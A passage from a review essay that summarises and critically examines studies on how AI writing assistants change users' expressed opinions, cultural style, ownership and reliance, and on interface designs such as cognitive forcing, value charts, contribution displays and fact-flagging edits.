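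Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what writers reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. A difference between the two paragraphs wouldn't have shown this by itself, because someone with firm opinions might write a hesitant paragraph and the AI might correct the impression.

In the UK study, AI made writers seem more opinionated, not more neutral as Abdulhai and colleagues found. The difference in tasks may explain this. The models in the UK study always had the writer's position and an instruction to express it, which they did forcefully. A chatbot that receives only a general question about money and happiness has no position to express, so it may cover both sides.

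### Why writers accepted the changes

Writers welcomed some of these effects. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptance of AI making their writing clearer was 80.8. Their acceptance of AI making their political views seem more extreme was only 35.0, yet they approved paragraphs that did this.

Röttger and colleagues first considered whether writers were unaware of the unwanted effects. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often these writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

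The researchers then tried to change the text itself. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. They also had the model generate several versions and used software to pick the one it predicted would seem closest to the writer's own stance. This significantly reduced the exaggeration, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

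The likely reason is that writers had liked text that seemed confident, clear and knowledgeable, and the selected paragraphs also seemed less so. Readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme, so it is hard to make writers seem more confident without also making them seem more extreme.

In two further studies, readers trusted the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs slightly more with real money, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. This advantage was 2.9 points where AI had most changed readers' impressions and was not significant where it had changed them least.

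Röttger and colleagues conclude from this that the distortion caused the extra persuasion. But AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. The AI paragraph may have a larger advantage in those cases because the human one is unconvincing, even if exaggeration doesn't make the AI one more persuasive.

### Polished political posts

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for a consistent political direction in such changes. They had nine language models improve human-written social media posts, or turn short arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the original voice and meaning.

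Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled texts that people had labelled as for or against. The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. For example, if a post against feminism scores 0.20 and its polished version scores 0.28, the bias is +0.08, although the post is still against feminism. The main analysis left out edits that moved a text to the opposite side, on the assumption that users would refuse to publish them.

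The models mostly shifted posts in the same directions. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the researchers' own summary (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), reports that the edits tended to make posts more favourable to gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and less favourable to atheism and the death penalty. The opinions a model gave when asked directly only moderately predicted its bias as an editor (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion but made other people's posts less favourable. Testing a model by asking for its opinions could therefore miss how it changes a user's text.

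The scores may also reflect style. If the posts against feminism in the original collection contain more insults or slang, a polite rewrite could resemble the favourable posts more closely even if it argued the same position. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the scores moved in the expected direction when they gave the model a political viewpoint. This shows that political viewpoint affects the scores, but it doesn't rule out an effect of tone.

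### From posts to public opinion

The changes in posts are measurements. The paper's claims about public opinion come from a mathematical model in which people on a social network repeatedly adjust their views after seeing each other's posts. Person i's opinion at the next step is

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(0) is the person's original opinion, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep giving that opinion. Wᵢⱼ is how much attention they give person j, and yⱼ(t) is j's opinion as it appears after AI editing. Without AI editing, y would equal x.

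Suppose the average opinion is 0.5 and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, which shifts the average post by 0.03. If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3 and people influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually rises by about 0.057, nearly twice as much. The effect grows because people respond to the edited posts, and the AI then edits posts that express their changed opinions.

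Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations with a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and the edits they had measured from one model. In the most extreme case, the shift in average opinion was 8.9 times the AI's initial bias.

These simulations used no real people's opinions. They assume that users who adopt AI let it edit every post, and that other people respond to a polished post as if it were the writer's exact view. The eight-week chatbot study by Velez and colleagues gives reason to doubt that small influences always build up, although it did not test whether effects spread between people. The headline that AI "can subtly manipulate opinion at scale" therefore describes a possibility that nobody has yet observed.

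A platform can also introduce bias through the instructions it gives a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X that adds context to posts, and found that it supported posts against abortion more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant when they removed one instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. This feature helps readers rather than writers, but writing tools also run on instructions that users never see.

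### Suggestions for Indian and American writers

Inline suggestions can influence style similarly, even when they are only a few words long. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour any culture.

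The suggestions cut the average time per task from 278 seconds to about 180 for Indians, and from 232 to 161 for Americans. Indians took 53% of their text from the AI, compared with 42% for Americans, but gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. They also modified suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, which is consistent with the suggestions suiting them less well.

The assistant always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but the details still differed from those in essays written without AI. One unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with AI also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but said more about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could describe many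 festivals.

Essays by Indians and Americans were more alike when both groups had AI suggestions, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. The suggestions brought Indians' essays closer to unaided American ones more than they brought Americans' essays closer to unaided Indian ones, although both effects were small. The statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as if they were independent, so the results are less certain than they appear.

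The leave request is especially informative because the task didn't require anything distinctively Indian or American. A program correctly identified the writer's country for 83% of the emails written without AI. With AI suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60%, compared with about 55% for always guessing the larger group. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain why the Indian and American essays converged, since suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

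### How a rewrite can keep the content but change the meaning

The largest study of AI and writing style seems more reassuring about AI's effect on meaning. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed over 880,000 texts and concluded that AI rewriting preserves core content but makes style more uniform.

In one experiment, researchers had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. In most combinations of model and instruction, the rewritten texts varied less in complexity than the originals. They also found that variation in published stories, local news and abstracts declined after ChatGPT's release. That decline is weaker evidence of AI's effect because other things changed over the same period, and the abstracts were already becoming more uniform.

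To check whether the rewrites preserved meaning, Sourati and colleagues compared embeddings of the original and rewritten texts. Of the similarity scores, 87% were above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. This result and Abdulhai and colleagues' findings can both be right, although they seem to conflict.

Two texts can score as similar even when their claims conflict, as with the sentences about Bob. Removing "perhaps" from an essay, or swapping "drawbacks" and "benefits" in one sentence, would barely affect the score because nearly all of the text stays the same.

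The studies also measured different things. Sourati and colleagues measured how far each text had moved from the original, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues measured whether many texts had moved in the same direction. A thousand posts could each stay very close to the original and still become slightly more favourable to gun control on average.

The type of text also matters. A story about someone tied to a chair has events to preserve but no political position to exaggerate, whereas the students' essays argued for a conclusion, and some of the requests invited the models to add material. Sourati and colleagues' results are good evidence that polishing usually preserves a text's subject, but weaker evidence that it preserves the strength of the writer's stated beliefs.

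Their other results show that even a purely stylistic change can mislead readers. They trained software to predict writers' characteristics from their text, then applied it to AI rewrites. The predictions became less accurate, and the rewrites made writers seem older, and more often male and Democratic, than they were. Human readers in the UK study made similar mistakes about education and income.

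### When writers want the change

Many writers use AI because they want to sound different. The office worker asking for a week off wants her email to sound polite and professional, and a conventional phrase may serve her better than a distinctive one. She may also not want her boss to be able to tell what her first language is. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that hiding clues to a writer's background can protect people from discrimination or surveillance. The writers in the UK study generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their background, but they had less reason than she does to want that change.

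The same change can make another text worse. Someone writing about Diwali for people who have never celebrated it probably wants to keep the references to the goddess and the earthen lamps, and a novelist may want to leave an awkward sentence as it is.

It is therefore better to judge a rewrite by what the writer asked for than by its similarity to the original. If the writer asked for grammar corrections, any change to a claim is an error, however fluent the result. If they asked for a more confident tone, removing "perhaps" is appropriate, but reversing the comparison between benefits and drawbacks is not. A rewrite is harder to judge when the writer asked the AI to "improve" a paragraph, because the request doesn't specify which qualities should stay the same. Most people would expect the rewrite to express their opinion more clearly, but the UK study suggests that it will often make the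 opinion stronger as well.

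## Length, form and timing of AI help

The designers of a writing tool decide how much text it offers, where the text appears and when the writer first sees it. Researchers have varied each of these choices, mostly in experiments on suggested text. The main exception is an experiment on food choices, in which all the AI's advice came with an explanation.

### A sentence or a paragraph

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of suggestion length in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*. They had 131 people each write three short argumentative pieces: one unaided, one with suggestions for the next sentence, and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. Pressing Tab brought up to five suggestions from GPT-3. Participants shared their screens on a video call so the researchers could see that they weren't using other AI tools.

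| Compared with writing unaided | Next sentence | Next paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | No significant change | Nearly a fifth faster |
| Satisfaction, out of 20 | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Ownership, out of 20 | −3.66 | −5.65 |

Dhillon and colleagues suggest that isolated sentences from the AI broke up writers' thinking, while paragraphs gave them a structure to work with. Participants in *Reactive Writers* also complained of interruptions, but in that study the AI's suggestions appeared automatically, whereas writers in Dhillon and colleagues' study could avoid them by not pressing Tab.

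The gain in quality from paragraph-length AI help is less certain than it looks, because its published standard error may be too low. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.06 for paragraphs and 0.13 for sentences. Every participant tried both kinds of help, and the two standard errors are nearly equal for most other outcomes. If the correct figure for paragraphs is also about 0.13, the gain could easily be due to chance.

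The researchers also report that quality rose when people moved from sentence suggestions to paragraph suggestions, which they attribute to learning, and fell when people lost the paragraph suggestions, which they attribute to over-reliance. But they used only three task orders. In all of them, the task after sentence suggestions was always paragraph suggestions, and the task after paragraph suggestions was always writing alone. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the earlier task from that of the current one.

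These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 was much worse than current models at following a writer's purpose. The closest newer evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose text editor suggested one sentence at a time. Writers took about 28% to 30% of their text from the AI, and the judged quality of the writing stayed stable. The researchers recommend limiting suggestions to about one sentence and letting writers accept them in pieces, but acknowledge that this may frustrate people who want more help. All their suggestions were short, so the study doesn't show that longer ones would have been worse.

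Neither study planted errors, so neither shows which length leads people to accept more bad text. Welzel and Vincent's comparison of outlines with full answers doesn't show this either, because the task changed along with the format.

### Chat, a shared page or questions

In a chat window, a person can get a whole text without writing any of it. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) tested whether people would be more involved if they also had a page that both they and the AI could edit. At a Sydney museum, 12 visitors wrote a short science-fiction story using only chat, and 11 wrote one using chat and a shared editor.

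Chat users mostly said they had supplied ideas and instructions. One compared this to giving someone a cake recipe, and said the result did "not feel like my work, even though I gave all the ideas". Editor users more often wrote something themselves and asked the AI to improve it. None of the differences in survey ratings was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 23 people.

In a second study, 25 people used an improved editor, with no comparison group. Most enjoyed it, but some couldn't tell which words the AI had changed. One had to "slowly read through and identify the changes". This adds to the work of checking, because the writer has to find a change before judging it. A shared editor might therefore make people more involved while also making a bad edit easier to miss. Two people who had let the AI do most of the work said the editor made no difference, so it doesn't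 guarantee involvement.

A more radical design withholds replacement text. *Towards Full Authorship with AI* (Kim, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes Textfocals, a Microsoft Word sidebar that shows summaries of a paragraph, questions about it and advice, but never edits the document. For the leave request, it might show a question about which week in June the writer means. The office worker can judge such a question or summary quite easily because she knows what she meant to say, even if she can't tell whether "apply for leave" sounds polite.

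Four university staff and professors tried Textfocals on their own drafts. One saw a passing remark listed among a paragraph's main concepts and thought of developing it. The tool's advice was harder to use. After reading that a paragraph should flow logically, the same participant wondered what "logical" meant. Another pasted the advice into a chatbot to get an example. If a tool withholds text, writers may therefore just get it from another tool. The study did not measure whether the drafts improved or whether the writers relied less on AI.

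### Thinking before taking advice

The best-known test of cognitive forcing, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), used a nutrition task rather than a writing task. Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

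Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They made a choice, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom tried two of the experiment's designs. The table shows what they did when the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove.

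| | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

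Forcing also made no significant difference to overall performance. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This loss was much smaller than the gain when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

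People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences were not significant. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a design protects people from errors.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that cognitive forcing may mainly help people who enjoy demanding thought. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in that group and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop could be due to chance. The evidence for unequal benefits is mixed, because the share who chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong rose by similar amounts in both groups, 21 and 17 percentage points respectively.

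### Writing first and using AI later

Drafting before using AI is a writer's nearest equivalent to deciding first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's proposal for dealing with water contamination it had caused. They read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Some could ask a chatbot about the documents, either for part of the session or throughout.

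Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about their reliability, and lost points for inventions, repetition and writing errors.

| When the chatbot was available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the session | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the session | 1.86 | 5.77 |
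| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed. According to the paper's abstract, early access impaired performance when people had enough time, but no two of the 30-minute groups differed significantly in essay score. Combined, the two groups that started alone scored about 1.2 points higher than the two that started with the chatbot. A rough calculation suggests that chance is unlikely to explain this gap, but the comparison wasn't planned.

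In the 30-minute sessions, people with early access had the chatbot for only the first 10 minutes, which left them 20 minutes to work alone, as long as the late-access group had before getting the chatbot. With early access, essays from the 30-minute sessions contained only 0.28 more of the writers' own arguments (those absent from the chatbot's replies) than essays from the 10-minute sessions, compared with an increase of 1.80 for late access. Starting with the AI's answers may therefore limit what people go on to think of, even after they no longer have the AI.

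Late access also made the essays less one-sided. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but the gap between the number for and the number against was smaller (3.42 compared with 4.41). Eight people who had argued only against the company's proposal added an average of about two points in its favour. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the city should accept, and it replied with both pros and cons.

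The researchers found no cases in their tests where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who write first are better at catching an AI's errors.

Related work on generating ideas has similar findings. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people listed ideas to support a claim about health, using a language model either from the start or only after thinking of their own ideas. According to Zhi and colleagues' summary, ideas were less original when people had the model from the start. Many writers may already prefer to begin alone. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six of the eight students with unlimited access to a language model started the essay themselves.

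### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review five AI drafts, including a persuasive essay and a news summary. Each draft came with a plan of the steps the AI had taken, which works partly as an explanation. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

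Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions over-relied on the AI least, and people who imagined a step failing over-relied most. These two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper concludes that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance, but this depends on a comparison with the question about a step failing, which may have been unhelpful.

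The statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks contradicts the raw figures on two points. In the raw figures, feedback was more accurate with the assumptions question than in the control group, and people judged sound drafts more accurately than drafts with errors. The model reverses both results, which would happen if it had counted inaccurate answers as accurate. As published, the study is weak evidence that any of these questions is better than none.

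In this study, participants had to answer the assumptions question about only one step, so they could choose a sound step and never examine the flawed one. Requiring students to justify each decision had a clearer benefit in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, possibly because those students had to consider every suggestion.

### Three design principles

These experiments suggest that designers should ask for the writer's view first, present arguments for more than one option, and make it as easy to accept some changes as to accept them all. There are two versions of the principle of asking for the writer's view first, and the evidence for them differs.

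| Principle | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Have people draft before using AI | Tested in writing | Zhi and colleagues: less one-sided essays with enough time, but low scores under time pressure |
| Ask for a brief decision or view first | Tested only elsewhere | Buçinca and colleagues: less over-reliance on one of two measures, averaged over three forcing designs |
| Show the case for more than one option | Tested only elsewhere | Bansal and colleagues: less agreement with the AI, but no significant gain in accuracy |
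| Make selective acceptance as easy as accepting everything | Untested | None that compares the effort directly |

Writers who record their view first can check a suggestion against it, but this may not be enough to protect them from the AI's influence. In the UK study by Röttger and colleagues, people usually preferred the AI's paragraph even after writing their own. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded some participants' opinions weeks in advance, and a biased assistant still changed those opinions.

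A tool that showed the case for more than one option would put a note beside each version of the leave request, perhaps "more formal" and "more friendly", so that neither looked like its recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tested this idea only on questions with right answers, and it may be more useful when both options are reasonable.

Tao and colleagues came closest to testing selective acceptance, but they did not try an easier way to reject one bad change. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes interfaces in which writers inspect and apply individual changes. It reports only informal evaluations and warns that such suggestions could still influence opinions. A fair test would compare a single "apply all" button with a list that lets writers remove any change with one click before applying the rest.

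### What friction costs

People use writing tools partly to save time and effort, and these principles reduce that saving. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a tool makes a writer wait 30 seconds for each of 100 suggestions, or 50 minutes in total, and this cuts acceptance of flawed suggestions by 16 percentage points, as in the food experiment. If 25 suggestions are flawed, the delay prevents four bad choices, which is about 12 minutes of waiting for each. If only five are flawed, it takes about an hour of waiting to prevent one. Such a delay might be worthwhile for citations in a court brief, but not for commas in an email. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision substantially.

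In the 10-minute sessions, people who had to wait for the chatbot had the lowest average score of any group, and 38% of them couldn't use it effectively. A tool that makes everyone draft first could therefore do the most harm when writers are on a tight deadline.

AI doesn't always save time. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, writers with greater access to the model took longer on average. People accept some extra work if they get something useful from it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* tested ways to get people to write longer prompts. 24 participants (80%) appreciated the accompanying suggestions and only four found them distracting or annoying, though participants who received more suggestions tended to report more effort.

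Companies may still have a commercial reason to avoid friction. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude letters and reflective writing, people who accepted more autocomplete suggestions rated the experience more highly but felt less ownership and control. Their well-being did not improve detectably more than that of people who accepted fewer. These are correlations, but a company that judged its tool only by users' ratings of the experience could favour designs that encourage acceptance.

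Inexperienced writers could also lose the most from friction, such as a strict limit on length, because they benefit most from help. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.53 points among people who didn't write regularly, compared with 0.07 among regular writers, and had no detectable effect on the few professionals.

Requiring a draft in English would similarly make the Korean office worker do the part she finds hardest. A tool could instead ask her to say, in Korean, what she wants from her boss and how she wants to sound. She would then have her own standard for judging the English suggestions, although none of these studies tested that design.

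## Telling writers about the AI's values, its sources and its share of the text

An interface can show writers what values the model expresses, which words it wrote or which of its claims are new, without changing the help the AI gives. Reading a chart or a label takes less time than waiting for advice or writing a draft first. This information doesn't include reasons to accept a suggestion, so the experiments on it concern suggested text rather than rationales.

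### A chart of the AI's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would use less of an assistant's text after seeing that it had values. It adapted an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that AI suggestions made Indians' essays more like Americans'. In the new study, 76 Americans and 73 Indians each wrote two short texts in English, on topics such as a favourite festival or a request for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered inline suggestions of up to ten words.

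To make the chart, the researchers chose 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They put each question to GPT-4o at least ten times and used its average or most common answer. In these answers, GPT-4o rated family as very important, politics as not at all important, and the importance of God in its life as 7 out of 10. Everyone who saw the chart saw the same AI answers.

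In the table, a higher similarity score means that the texts in a group were more alike.

| Group | Before writing | AI-written share of the text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chart (40 people) | Answered the 15 questions | 36.4% | 0.531 |
| Chart only (39) | Saw the AI's answers | 23.8% | 0.462 |
| Questions, then chart (34) | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers | 29.7% | 0.581 |
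| Comparison (36) | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers beside their own | 32.2% | 0.596 |

Gao and colleagues report that the AI-written share of the text was 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw the AI's values, a relative reduction from about 36% to about 29%. Only the chart-only group differed significantly from the group without a chart, and a test of all four groups together found no significant difference (p = 0.127).

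The result for the chart-only group is also less certain than it looks, because the test treated each person's two texts as independent. If the AI's shares of the two texts were moderately correlated (0.5), the p-value would rise from about 0.006 to about 0.02, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.0167.

The order of the tasks is a bigger problem. The chart-only group answered the 15 questions after writing, while everyone else answered them before. That group therefore differed from the group without a chart in two ways, either of which could have affected how people wrote. A fairer comparison is between the group without a chart and the people who answered the questions and then saw the same chart. The AI-written share was about 7 percentage points lower among those who saw the chart, which could be due to chance. A fifth group that saw neither the questions nor the chart before writing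 would help separate the two effects.

### Less AI text, but more similar essays

The chart-only group wrote the most distinctive texts. Gao and colleagues found personal details in 60% of them, compared with 39% of those written without a chart. One participant described an elf who delivered new Christmas pyjamas every year. Requests for leave stayed vague in every group, and only 16% gave a specific reason, though that is not necessarily a fault in an email to a boss.

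In the comparison group, however, texts were more alike than those written without a chart. This increase in similarity was almost as large as the decrease in the chart-only group. The researchers had predicted that the charts would make texts more distinctive and tested only for that, so the paper lists the increase as not significant. The tests also seem to have treated pairs of texts as independent, which makes all the differences in similarity less certain.

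Still, the comparison group used slightly less AI text than people without a chart, and its essays were more alike. A smaller AI share therefore doesn't guarantee more individual writing. People can also write common phrases, such as "spending time with family", without AI.

Gao and colleagues suggest that people who compared the AI's values with their own may have come to see the AI as more like a person and to trust it more. They also suggest that people may have ignored the comparison because it oversimplified their values. The experiment did not test either explanation.

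### Why a chart might reduce AI use

If the chart helped people resist a bias, we would expect the suggestions to express the values it displayed. The researchers had GPT-4o classify all 21,557 suggestions as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards each of the AI's 15 answers. For 13 of the answers, at least 85% of the suggestions were neutral. The main exceptions were the answers about family and leisure, which about a third of the suggestions supported, but few people writing about a holiday would want to resist the idea that family matters.

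Writers therefore had little of the bias shown in the chart to correct. The chart may instead have changed how they saw the assistant. Someone who thinks the assistant has its own outlook may be less willing to let it describe their mother's cooking, even if its next suggestion is harmless.

One result seems to support the idea that people were reacting to a conflict of values. Among those who saw the AI's values, people whose own answers differed more from the AI's used less of its text. But this is a correlation, and the analysis did not control for country. Across the experiment, Indians took 44% of their text from the AI and Americans 18%. If Americans' answers also differed more from the AI's, country could explain the link.

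A further experiment could show some writers a chart with the AI's answers reversed. If they cut their use of AI text as much as writers who see the accurate chart, the effect wouldn't depend on accuracy. A company could then reduce reliance by misinforming its users.

The experiment doesn't show that over-reliance fell, because nobody judged which suggestions the writers should have rejected. Some may have rejected wording that would have improved their text. The researchers also didn't measure whether the suggestions changed anyone's opinions. Warnings about bias did not detectably protect opinions in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, so there is little reason to assume that a chart would.

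### Marking the AI's share of the text

Other tools show writers which parts of a text came from the AI. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) presented an editor that highlights AI-written text in orange and AI-influenced text in green, beside a timeline of when the writer used the AI. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites it as evidence that showing AI contributions helps writers reflect on their use of AI and keep a sense of control.

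Hu, Zhang and colleagues had more mixed results in *Plotania* (2026). They first interviewed ten fiction writers, one of whom wanted to be able to see the ratio of AI to human writing at any time. They then built a story editor, also called Plotania, that shows this ratio as percentages and marks each contribution in colour. Twenty hobbyist and emerging writers used it for four 12-minute sessions each, with and without the display and with and without comments from simulated readers.

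| | Neither feature | Display of AI contributions only |
|---|---|---|
| Felt able to tell their own contributions from the AI's (out of 7) | 5.00 | 5.95 |
| Felt in control of creative decisions (out of 7) | 5.31 | 5.26 |
| Uses of AI per session | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Hu and colleagues consider the study large enough to establish only the improvement in the first row. The drop in AI use could be due to chance. The improvement was in how well writers thought they could tell the contributions apart, and nobody tested whether they could. Zindulka and colleagues found that a week later, people often mistook an AI's ideas for their own, so a delayed memory test would show whether the display had a lasting benefit.

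The evidence of anxiety comes from interviews. One participant felt anxious when the AI's share of the text exceeded their own and wondered whether they had written the story independently. Another worried that publishing platforms would treat the work as AI-generated. Some participants later found the display useful for editing, and one compared it to a plagiarism checker.

A third participant had written 300 to 400 words of outline and was annoyed that the display gave the AI more credit. To calculate the percentages, a language model compares the text before and after each use of the AI and classifies the changes, and the system gives the AI a high weight for anything it expands or polishes. A writer who invents the plot and asks the AI to turn it into prose may therefore get little credit. The system may also give writers too much credit when they rephrase an AI's idea, as keystroke logs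 can.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their system measured text similarity and missed work such as planning and judgement. They can't tell whether writers were anxious because they could see the AI's share or because the figure was misleading. Writers might also dislike an accurate figure, but it would give them a sound reason to reconsider a passage.

Writers may also try to improve a percentage they are shown. Hu and colleagues describe writers avoiding AI to keep their scores favourable, and a user of Welzel and Vincent's live similarity panel tried to lower its bars. Zhang and colleagues propose a live meter of the AI's share together with lasting marks on the passages it wrote, but have tested neither. The marks seem more useful than the meter because they show a writer which sentences to reread. Hu and colleagues suggest hiding such information while someone is writing and showing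 it when they pause, but this is also untested.

### Showing co-authors the prompts

When several people write a document together, one may use AI without the others knowing. Joshi and Yeh (2026), in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, asked 16 people to write persuasive essays in pairs, using an editor that varied how much it showed each person about their partner's use of AI. The partners, who already knew each other, brainstormed together, then took turns writing a paragraph while the other watched.

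| What the partner saw | Understanding of the writer's thinking (median, out of 7) | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new text | 2 | 4th |
| A label saying "Generated by AI" | 3 | 3rd |
| The prompt and the original text, once the writer had accepted the result | 6 | 1st |
| Everything, including the prompt as the writer typed it | 7 | 2nd |

Half the participants described some discomfort about sharing their prompts, especially when their partner could watch them type. One was glad to share only finished prompts and said, "I don't want them to think I am stupid." Comfort ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a difference. Five participants said they might feel less comfortable with someone such as a supervisor.

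One participant thought the label made things worse, since it gave a reason to distrust the text but didn't help anyone judge it. The prompt and the original text are more useful because they show what the writer asked for. If the prompt was "correct the grammar" and the new version reaches a different conclusion, a co-author can see that the AI went beyond the request.

This benefit is plausible, but Joshi and Yeh did not test it. Five participants valued being able to check AI text for mistakes, but the study did not measure whether they found any. It also can't show whether sharing prompts reduces the use of AI, because participants had to accept at least three AI responses in each stage.

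Sharing prompts may spread the influence of an AI or a partner. One participant said that seeing a partner's prompt "hijacked my own thought process" and blocked ideas they would otherwise have had.

### Flagging new facts in an edit

InkSync, an editor presented in *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), has the closest link between information and accuracy. Chatbots usually return a whole revised draft, which leaves the writer to find the changes, so InkSync has the model list each edit as a piece of original text and its replacement. The editor shows deleted words in red and new ones in green within the document, and the writer accepts or dismisses each edit. Edits requested through chat also come with an "Accept All" button.

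The model also labels each edit by whether it adds information not in the document. This is easier than checking whether the information is true, because the model only has to compare the edit with the document. The researchers checked 200 edits by hand and agreed with the label on 97.5% of them.

The label starts a three-stage process:

1. The editor warns the writer that an edit contains new, unverified information.
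2. If the writer chooses to verify it, the editor suggests web searches that open with one click.
3. Later, the writer or someone else can open an audit view, which highlights any AI text still in the document and offers the same searches.

In the first of two user tests, which left out the warnings, 52 people edited sales emails for an invented travel agency. People worked faster when the AI's edits appeared in the document than when they had to copy in a chatbot's suggestions by hand, but their emails were not significantly better. About 15% of emails by people who could ask the AI for new content contained a major factual error, compared with 6% of emails by people who edited by hand or had only automatic language corrections. Evidently, people did not always check the changes, even when they could see each one clearly.

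The second test, with 35 people, examined the warnings. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to include subtle factual errors in some of its replies, so that about half of the suggested edits were inaccurate. Participants kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits without the warnings and searches and 43.5% with them. When a participant also audited the finished email, the two stages together caught 73%.

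Laban and colleagues describe the second figure as a 44% reduction in the inaccurate edits that people accepted, but the share accepted fell from 76.6% to 56.5%, a reduction of about a quarter. Time may have limited the benefit. Participants checked about two of the roughly six suggestions they received per session. Each check took an average of 44 seconds, so checking all six would have taken most of a five-minute task.

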